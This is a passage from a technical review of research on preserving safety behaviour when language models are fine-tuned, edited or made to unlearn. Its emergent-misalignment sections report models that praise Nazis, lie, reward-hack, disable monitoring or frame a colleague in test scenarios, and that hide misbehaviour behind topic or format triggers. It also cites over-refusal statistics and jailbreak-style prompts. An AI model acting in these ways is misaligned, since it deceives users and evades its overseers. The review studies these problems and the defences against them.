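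The damage is also easy to reverse. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. Even without further training, starting the model's answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. It would be hard to relearn the whole range of harmful requests from ten examples, which suggests that the model had kept much of what it learned about them. Forgotten facts can also be recovered this way. In one case, training again on a tenth of them brought back most of the others.

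The prefix test is weaker than it looks, because almost any text that continues an apology will be a refusal. Without the same test on harmless questions, it can't show that the model still distinguishes them from harmful ones.

Some of the evidence for where the damage occurred is even weaker. Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's activation at the first word of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model computes that word almost directly from that activation, so the copy would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. Copying earlier layers restored less of the preference, which is more informative.

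They also found that one measure of sensitivity rose 11-fold in the last layer for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. This measure rises whenever the model becomes less sure of refusing. In a model with one weight that refuses with probability $p$, it equals $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.0001 when $p$ is 99% and 0.56 when $p$ is 25%. The increase may therefore be a result of the lost refusals and not their cause, although that doesn't explain why the measure fell in the middle layers.

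If the routing account is right, a null-space method has to protect the late layers' outputs on harmful requests. There is no particular reason to expect this from a projector built from Wikipedia facts, like AlphaEdit's. A projector built from the late layers' inputs on harmful requests could protect those outputs, but only while the earlier layers keep producing the same inputs. An edit confined to a late layer leaves those inputs unchanged for the first word of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, so the protected inputs go out of date as training proceeds.

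The four explanations are more compatible than the papers imply. Conflicting examples could determine how strongly fine-tuning pushes against safety behaviour, curvature could determine how that push grows, and a fragile last stage could explain why the model loses refusals before knowledge. The easy recovery of refusals is the most useful finding for a developer, because it suggests that a small amount of the right data can preserve them.

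### Continual-learning methods compared

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat refusals as an old task that the model forgets while learning a new one. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify by sentiment, or 10,000 coding tasks. Three of the six methods they compared replay or consult stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data:

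- *DER* stores the safe model's raw output scores on each example and penalises the squared distance from them.
- *A-GEM* applies gradient correction, with a refusal gradient computed from the examples.
- *Refresh* trains on the examples directly, with a small unlearning step before each update.

The other methods use no stored examples during training. *LwF* keeps the model's last activations on the new data close to those of the safe model. *MagMax* merges the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *EWC* stands for elastic weight consolidation. The table gives percentages, and the percentage of unsafe answers is an average over three safety tests.

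| Method | Unsafe after maths | Maths score | Unsafe after sentiment | Sentiment score | Unsafe after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
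| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

All three methods that used stored examples kept unsafe answers below 2%. Their maths scores fell by two or three points, but with only 500 test questions, a difference that small could be chance. The result for ordinary fine-tuning shows that LoRA alone isn't a reliable safeguard and that the type of new data matters a lot.

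A-GEM's success is evidence against the strongest claims about curvature. Springer and colleagues expect first-order projections like A-GEM to fail, but here it removed nearly all the damage. Unlike a fixed projector, A-GEM recomputes the refusal gradient at every step, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge could help.

EWC did badly on maths, possibly because its penalty barely protects the weights that produce confident refusals. DER avoids this problem by constraining the model's outputs directly.

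Learning without Forgetting (LwF) suits a developer with no safety data because it needs only the new examples and a copy of the original model. But it constrains the model only on the new data, so it probably preserves refusals only if they share much of the computation the model uses on that data. In an unlearning edit, applying LwF to the forget set would also counteract the intended change.

Fraser and colleagues changed the new data itself. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to them. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the original answers, and after one pass through Dolly it was slightly safer than before training. This fits the finding that training on a model's own answers changes its outputs less. If the model had no chat training to begin with, though, its own answers would also have taught it less about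 following instructions. The approach cannot teach a model new facts.

### How many safety examples are enough

Bianchi and colleagues had earlier added randomly chosen safety examples to ordinary instruction data. According to Alssum and colleagues' summary of the results, adding up to 5% safety examples was enough to keep a model safe, and adding more made it refuse too often.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples work best. They sorted examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set of 2,483 by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it. Refusals of harmful instructions helped most. The paper's behaviour-aware method uses only these, in equal numbers from each category of harm. The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus the safety examples. The harm score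 runs from 0 to 4, and the last two columns give the percentage of unsafe answers to prompts written to get round refusals.

| Safety examples | Relative to the new data | Harm score, random | Harm score, behaviour-aware | Unsafe answers, random | Unsafe answers, behaviour-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58 | about 58 |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
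| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 250 to 350 examples. Careful selection helps most at around 150, where it achieves about as much as 200 random ones. By 500 the choice hardly matters. (The abstract credits a 41% reduction in harm to 0.05% extra data. The matching result in the paper used 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

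The model appears to be Llama 2 without chat training. If so, the table shows how many examples it takes to teach refusals, which may be more than it takes to preserve them. With 100 behaviour-aware examples, the chat version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 0.70, compared with 1.57 for the version without chat training.

More safety data eventually makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Pham and colleagues found that such refusals rose with the number of safety examples, while the gains in safety shrank. They don't identify a point where the added refusals outweigh the benefit. The examples themselves may cause some of the problem. Bianchi and colleagues' dataset contains unnecessary refusals, including one that answers a request to research robbery laws with a reminder that robbery is illegal. Leaving these out didn't stop over-refusal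 from rising with the amount of data.

The 5% figure isn't a safe limit for every method. When Alssum and colleagues used that share, the rate of refusing harmless prompts after maths training was 14.4% with DER, 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. A tenth of the new data in these runs was harmful, which made them harder than the runs in the main comparison. Under the same conditions, cutting DER's safety examples from 250 to 50, or 1% of the new data, raised unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

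It isn't clear that DER caused the extra refusals. It trains the model to keep the outputs it had after safety training, and the model may already have refused too much at that point. To find out, a developer would have to measure over-refusal both before and after fine-tuning. The paper describes the stored examples as harmful prompts with refusals. Adding harmless prompts that resemble them, paired with helpful answers, might reduce the problem, because DER would then help preserve how the model responds to both kinds of request.

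Comparing defences across papers is even harder. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) counted 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

For a targeted edit, a reasonable starting point is to add refusals equal to 1% or 2% of the training examples, spread across categories of harm, with a similar number of harmless lookalikes. In a small edit, 1% may be only a handful of examples, so it makes sense to use at least 50. In the virology edit, the refusals should also cover requests unrelated to biology, because the edit can make the model less likely to refuse those too. The developer can then repeat the edit with three to five random seeds and compare the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals with the original model's. If unsafe answers have risen, a short round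 of training on 10 to 50 more safety examples may be enough to repair the damage, but it won't restore lost knowledge. When Guo and colleagues repaired the fully fine-tuned versions of Llama, MMLU scores recovered by two points at most.

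## Changing one value or refusal policy without changing others

Developers sometimes change their minds about what a model should value, so they don't always want to keep every refusal. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its models should act in certain ways. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A developer may also want a much smaller change. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that medical advice can be harmful in some situations but essential in a medical chatbot. A company building such a chatbot may want the model to discuss drug doses it currently won't discuss, while keeping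 its other refusals.

### Why the scope of a value is harder to state

A developer who edits a fact and has stated which other facts stay fixed can deduce what else must change. Deduction helps less with values, because different principles can justify the same change. Suppose the medical chatbot should now tell nurses the highest safe dose of a sedative. If the reason is that health workers need direct answers, the model should still refuse an anonymous teenager, but if the reason is that every package leaflet contains the figure, it should answer the teenager too. Training examples in which only nurses ask are consistent with both reasons. A written explanation like Anthropic's can establish which reason the developer meant, but it can't show which one the model learned.

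*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapts the CounterFact test to moral judgments. Its dataset has more than 1,200 edits, divided among four ethical theories, and GPT-4 generated most of the material. Each edit replaces the word or phrase a model uses to judge an action. For example, one edit changes the ending of "Stealing from a store is seen as" from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion". The tests reword the action or the verb, and ten neighbourhood prompts describe other actions for which the old judgment should stay.

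The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the four theories. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts that got the new judgment. The last gives the average change in probability on neighbourhood prompts, in percentage points. SERAC stores edits outside the weights.

| Method | Edited judgment | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 16 | 18 | 0.05 |
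| LoRA | 100 | 86 | 93 | 0.09 |
| ROME | 100 | 27 | 79 | 0.04 |
| SERAC | 100 | 75 | 73 | 0.00 |
| IKE | 100 | 81 | 57 | 0.27 |

ROME ties each edit to a single key, and its edits often had no effect when the action was reworded, for example as "Shoplifting from a retail outlet". They had changed the model's response to the original wording more than its judgment of theft.

The tiny changes on neighbours are weak evidence that the edits had few side effects, because the measure could hardly have shown large changes. If a model gives the old judgment a probability of 0.1% and the edit reduces it to zero, the score is only 0.1 points. GPT-2 XL may well have given many of these judgments very low probabilities. For care ethics and virtue ethics, Ripa and Davies found that the old and new judgments had almost the same probability before editing, and those theories also had the smallest changes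 on neighbours. They acknowledge that their test of side effects is limited.

A more sensitive measure would still require us to know the right answers. The neighbourhood prompts for the shop-theft edit include tax evasion, embezzlement and illegal downloading, and the benchmark counts any change in the model's answers to them as damage. But the edit doesn't settle whether the answers on illegal downloading or embezzlement should change. Someone who came to see shoplifting as social rebellion might reasonably see illegal downloading the same way, and embezzlement differently.

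Unlike an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, a value edit often replaces a judgment with one that doesn't conflict with it. Stealing, for example, can be both a crime and a rebellion. Another edit changes the benefit of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism, but someone could believe in both benefits without changing any value. A developer therefore has to decide what each value edit should change, because the wording of a single judgment doesn't specify it.

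### How lost refusals spread between topics

Side effects on refusal policies are easier to measure, because a tester can count refusals on each topic. Mushtaq and colleagues lowered refusals on one topic in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured refusals on six others. The next table shows the percentage of prompts that Mistral refused when the target was a topic they call "safety". The last two columns show the results when they also trained the model on examples of refusals from the other topics.

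| Topic | Before | After unlearning | Unlearning with retained refusals | Fine-tuning with retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 27.7 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 96.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 99.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 53.1 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 22.8 |
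| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 97.5 |

Refusals fell by 57 points on bias prompts, about as much as on the target, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 59.1% to 58.0%.

Ordinary fine-tuning without retained refusals did similar harm, leaving bias refusals at 45.0%. Adding retained refusals raised that rate to 96.0% with fine-tuning, close to the original, but only to 56.5% with unlearning. The gap was smaller for Qwen, at 85% with fine-tuning and 70% with unlearning, from an original 100%. Unlearning may affect refusals on other topics more because it makes the wording of refusals less likely, and all the topics share that wording.

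This took far more retained data than the 1% or 2% of safety examples that seems a reasonable start when the new training is unrelated to refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues tried retain sets one, two and three times the size of the target set and reported the best result. The retain sets combined harmless instructions with refusals drawn equally from each topic. A larger share makes sense here because the target examples directly train the model not to refuse.

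Restoring refusals can also raise them above their original rate. With fine-tuning, the model refused 99% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 67% before the edit. This is also collateral damage unless the developer wanted it. The model's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 42% to 11.5%, so it hadn't become more cautious in general. It may have learned to recognise the style of the cybersecurity prompts.

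The damage was narrower when the target was cybersecurity instead. Mistral's refusals on safety prompts fell from 94% to 64%, but no other topic lost more than seven points. Mushtaq and colleagues relate this difference to overlap between the topics' representations. For each topic, they took the activations for 200 prompts at an early layer and found the main direction in which those activations vary. Mistral's cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other topic.

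This fits the overlap account of damage to facts, but two targets are limited evidence. The safety prompts also came from four general collections, so the safety edit was probably broader. Overlap did not predict the damage to every topic, since refusals on toxicity barely changed in Mistral. A developer could still use the comparison to decide which topics most need retained refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

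Mushtaq and colleagues call this loss of refusals emergent misalignment, but the term usually means something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes a model that has lost its refusals, which complies with harmful requests, from an emergently misaligned model, which also behaves badly across a wide range of ordinary prompts.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training models to write insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

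Editing a harmless preference can damage values that matter much more. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art. Its average score on four tests of misalignment, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Two of the tests describe situations in which the model could disable monitoring or frame a colleague.

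*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that training finds a broad change because it is easier to learn than a narrow one. The paper reports that the broad change is more stable and needs a smaller weight update for the same effect.

In a linear model, changing one value without changing others takes a larger update, for the same reason that a fact edit does when it must leave an overlapping key alone. Suppose every medical prompt has the vector $(1,0.5)$ and every other prompt has $(1,0)$. The first entry represents what all requests to an assistant share, and the second appears only in medical ones. Raising a score for bad advice by 1 on medical prompts without changing it on others requires an update of length 2. The smallest update that raises the score by 1 on medical prompts has length 0.89, but it also raises the score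 on all other prompts by 0.8. Gradient descent on medical prompts alone converges to this smaller update.

The linear model doesn't explain why the broad solution had a lower loss in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, because in the model both updates fit the training data perfectly. One possible reason, given in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, is that a narrow rule requires the model to recognise each medical prompt as medical, and a single mistake can add a lot to the loss.

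Training can still produce the narrow solution if it penalises changes to the model's behaviour in other domains. Two of the same researchers did this with a KL penalty in an earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and the resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. However, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that even a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment spread. A value edit that looks narrow when the developer finishes it may therefore not stay narrow if a customer fine-tunes the model later.

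It is still unclear why narrow training generalises so broadly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for training prompts with those for test prompts. The more the two sets of activations overlapped, the more similarly training shifted them, as the linear model would predict. Activations recorded before training also helped predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards.

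Tagade and colleagues argue instead that the training destabilises the model's character as an assistant. After training, most of their models gave many different answers to "Who are you?". Removing the standard prompt that gives Qwen2.5-32B its name reduced the misalignment caused by training on bad data, by more than half for risky financial advice. Both accounts could be right, because an assistant's character might be part of what all its prompts have in common.

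Some results may be caused more by the data than by either mechanism. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers corrected for length, models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed.

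### Defences and their cost to wanted learning

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that a company could apply during fine-tuning. They trained the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. The bad behaviour in that domain stands in for the change a developer wants, so a good defence should let the model learn it but stop it from spreading to other domains.

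- The *KL penalty* holds output probabilities in place on the new training data.
- The *feature-distance* penalty, LDIFS, does the same for activations at every fifth layer.
- A *persona vector* is the average difference between a model's activations when it gives evil answers and when it gives helpful ones. Adding this vector during training supplies some of the bad behaviour from outside, so the weights have less need to move in that direction. The developer removes it afterwards.
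- An *inoculation prompt* works in a similar way by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The developer leaves the prompt out when people use the model.
- *Interleaving* is a form of replay that mixes general instructions and good answers into the new data.

Kaczér and colleagues chose the interleaved examples either at random or by perplexity gap. For each example $d$, they computed the average loss per token under the aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and under models that they had deliberately misaligned with data from the other domains, $L_{\text{mis}}$. They preferred examples with a high value of

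$$s_d=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps examples with unusually low losses from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. These are the answers that a model would get worse at predicting if it became misaligned, so training on them resists the change. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the full method filters them out.

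The table gives percentages for the smaller model, averaged over the four kinds of bad data. A judge model scored the answers. The algebra task changes the meaning of the arithmetic symbols, so the model has to learn rules that contradict its earlier training. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model with three billion weights learned mathematics by reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Bad answers in the trained domain | Algebra with changed symbols | Mathematics |
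|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 87.7 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | n/a |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, 5% at random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, 5% by perplexity gap | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | n/a |

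The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment, but it also blocked about half of the intended change, and the model learned almost none of the altered algebra. Unlike the penalty in the research update, this one applied to the target examples. With the coefficient lowered from 0.1 to 0.03, the model learned nearly all of the narrow behaviour (34.4%), but 10.7% of its general answers were misaligned. The penalty was less harmful on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it.

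The feature-distance penalty made almost no difference, even when Kaczér and colleagues increased its coefficient a hundredfold. It may have been too weak to matter at any of those settings.

Persona vectors nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but they interfered with learning the intended task much more in some cases than in others. The model learned to write insecure code as readily as before, yet it gave bad legal advice only 3.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% without the defence. In reinforcement learning, its accuracy in mathematics fell below the 66.3% it had scored before any training. The model writes its own answers while the vector is active, which probably leaves few good answers to reinforce.

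The inoculation prompt hardly slowed learning in the smaller model, but it prevented less than half of the misalignment. In the larger model, it prevented more of the misalignment but also slowed learning more. Misaligned answers fell from 30.3% to 4.5%, and bad answers in the trained domain fell from 44.4% to 31.7%.

Interleaving reduced learning the least. The next table shows misalignment on general questions for different amounts of added data, measured as a percentage of the new training set.

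| Added data | 7B, random | 7B, perplexity gap | 32B, random | 32B, perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 9.6 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Adding 1% of data was clearly too little for either model, and adding 5% removed most of the misalignment. Selecting the data helped, but less reliably than Kaczér and colleagues suggest. With 20% added data, 30% of the smaller model's general answers were incoherent when the data was random and 13% when it was selected. In the larger model, random data led to slightly fewer incoherent answers (7% against 8%). With 5% added data, selection without the filter for refusals left 11.3% of the larger model's answers misaligned, which was worse than random choice. Each figure comes from a single run for each kind of bad data,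 so small differences may be due to chance.

In the larger model, answers written by the original model helped coherence more than random data from elsewhere did. With the original model's answers making up 5% of the data, 1.8% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 7.4% for random data. Misalignment was about the same.

Tagade and colleagues interleaved the training data with the original model's answers to questions about itself. When they trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, these self-reports reduced misalignment more than ordinary instructions or an inoculation prompt did. Combining the self-reports with the inoculation prompt reduced it further. The model then learned fewer of the unpopular tastes, but it still learned some. At the highest setting, self-reports made up a third of all the training data, or one for every two other examples.

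The defence was much weaker against training on insecure code. GPT-4.1 still described itself accurately after that training, so there may have been less for the self-reports to repair. When Tagade and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 on self-reports from its misaligned version, it became about as misaligned as that version.

### When clean data hides the behaviour

Interleaving may look more effective than it is, because a model can learn to limit its bad behavior to contexts that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned, and the rate was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure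 code.

Kaczér and colleagues added clean data equal to 20% or 50% of the size of a bad dataset, which made the mixture 83% or 67% bad. Those proportions are within the range that Dubiński and colleagues tested, so some of the misalignment that interleaving appeared to prevent may have remained without showing up in answers to general questions.

The condition can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisoned fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Later training on 10,000 helpful conversations didn't remove this kind of conditional behaviour from models trained on insecure code. Prompts that resembled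 an inoculation prompt could also trigger it. Still, these defences often lowered the rate of bad behaviour, even in the triggering context.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which adding clean data increased misalignment. Their bad data showed reward hacking (gaming the stated criterion for a task), and every example carried an inoculation prompt. After training on this data alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not much more than the 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training set was instead the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%.

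A regression model explains how this could happen. Each of $n_p$ bad examples contains both a task feature and a trigger, such as the inoculation prompt. Each of $n_c$ clean examples contains the task without the trigger. Let $t$ be how strongly the model links the bad trait to the task, and $g$ how strongly it links the trait to the trigger. Training then amounts to minimising

$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+q\,n_c\,t^2+a\,t^2+c\,g^2,$$

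where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalise changes from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a more prominent feature than the trigger. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Without clean data, the last fraction is large and $g$ is small, so the model links the trait to the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. With clean examples of the same task, the task no longer predicts the trait, and only the trigger does.

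In the clearest experiment, the bad data was 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to speak German, wrote them for a user called Michael. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula gives $g=0.03$ without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean lists. In the experiment, the share of German answers rose from 0% to 72% for prompts that mentioned Michael and stayed at 0% for other names.

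The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data should have little effect, which was mostly true. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions from Alpaca raised misalignment under the inoculation prompt to 9.7%, and school mathematics problems left it at 6.0%. However, the formula doesn't cover every case, since enough bad data sometimes taught the trait without any clean data. The experiments also used only small models and constructed datasets.

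A developer who wants the chatbot to tell nurses sedative doses, but not anonymous users, can teach this condition with closely matched pairs of examples. However, the model may learn a different condition. If every nurse in the training data writes in clipped clinical prose and every anonymous user writes casually, the model may learn to respond to style. The developer should therefore vary the wording, format and length of both kinds of request independently of who is asking. The examples of refusals to be preserved on other topics should also include requests written in clinical prose, so that the new permission doesn't extend to anyone who sounds like a nurse.

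## Measuring the damage and stating a bound

Carefully chosen training data makes a model less likely to learn the wrong condition, but the developer still has to test the edited model to find out whether it did. An average score over a fixed set of questions can miss serious damage.

### Gaps that standard benchmarks miss

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for ordinary questions that the original model answers well but the edited model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. They tested the Zephyr model from which Li and colleagues had removed hazardous biology knowledge, and three versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct that had unlearned harmful answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons.

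They built two sets of questions for each model. For the nearby set, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For the searched set, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the edited model would answer badly, and kept only the questions with the worst answers. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that scored 1, which usually means they were gibberish or incomplete. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers.

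| Edit | MMLU before | MMLU after | Nearby questions | Searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (Zephyr) | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7 | 98.7 |
| NPO with retained data | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| LLMU | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2 | 89.4 |

Zephyr gave worthless answers to 48 of 105 nearby questions. For example, it could no longer coherently explain how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine.

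The 98.7% is 74 of 75 questions that the researchers had selected because the model failed on them, so it can't be used to estimate how often users would see a failure. The 45.7% is more informative because the researchers didn't select those questions for their bad answers, but it applies only to questions written around keywords from the forget set.

Repairing the gaps was difficult. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the failed questions with a KL penalty, it again answered nearby questions well, but 90% of its answers to the original harmful prompts were harmful again. They also added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the edit from the start. Over three rounds, the share of worthless answers to nearby questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, although the retain set included many of those questions. A new search after each round found more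 failures. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for similar gaps in models that also process images.

### Test conditions that flatter the editor

Tests of fact edits can also be too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The edited models got 38.5% right on average in a realistic test, compared with about 96% in the kind of test editing papers normally use.

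To find out why, they changed the test conditions one at a time for 3,000 questions on Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

| Test condition | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
| Prompt includes a task instruction | 93.0 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 80.0 | 59.2 |
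| A judge model decides whether the answer is right | 78.3 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

The usual test feeds the model the correct answer as it generates. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies "Horacio" before checking the next word, even if the model would have started with a different name. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors. One edited model correctly gave April 1st as the end of April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

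The same shortcuts hide collateral damage. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in three models and tested them on unrelated questions. Average specificity was 21% in the usual test and 4% in the realistic one, excluding GRACE, which preserved all the unrelated answers but made almost no edits work.

### An automated search for side effects

Both kinds of test require someone to decide beforehand what to ask and what counts as a failure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts from text the models generate.

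The original and edited models respond to the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and proposes a difference between them. A second model sees this hypothesis and one new prompt with its response, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model. If the hypothesis is useful, responses from the two models should get different ratings. Each hypothesis is tested statistically for this difference, with a correction for the number of tests, so that on average at most 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

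In a test where a model was instructed to adopt one of 36 known traits, such as an interest in art, the search identified the trait in every run.

They then used ROME to make ten edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler had lived when he died. On a set of 135 personality traits and attitudes, the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers shifted by only about 0.015 on average. But when the researchers asked for free text on the same subjects, their search confirmed an average of 41 of 135 hypothesized differences. The edited model's text drifted toward the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. The model also responded to ordinary prompts as if they were psychological questionnaires, and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

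The political drift is plausible, since Tirana and Tajikistan were both among the new answers. The evidence for the moral change is weaker. A hypothesis often combines several differences, and it can pass even if only one of them is real. GPT-5 summarised the accepted hypotheses into themes, but nobody tested the themes. The differences were also modest. For the accepted hypotheses on personality, the ratings put a pair of responses, one from each model, in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the rating model with either of two others roughly halved the number of accepted hypotheses across all the prompt sets.

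The choice of prompts also matters. For a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter, the search confirmed no hypotheses on the personality prompts, but it confirmed an average of 10 out of 50 on prompts that asked the model to finish sentences from Wikipedia. The edited model more often left those sentences incomplete or filled them with errors. At about ten cents per hypothesis, a developer can afford to try many kinds of prompt, but Pope and colleagues warn that the search looks at typical responses and may miss rare failures.

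### Comparing edits at the same level of damage

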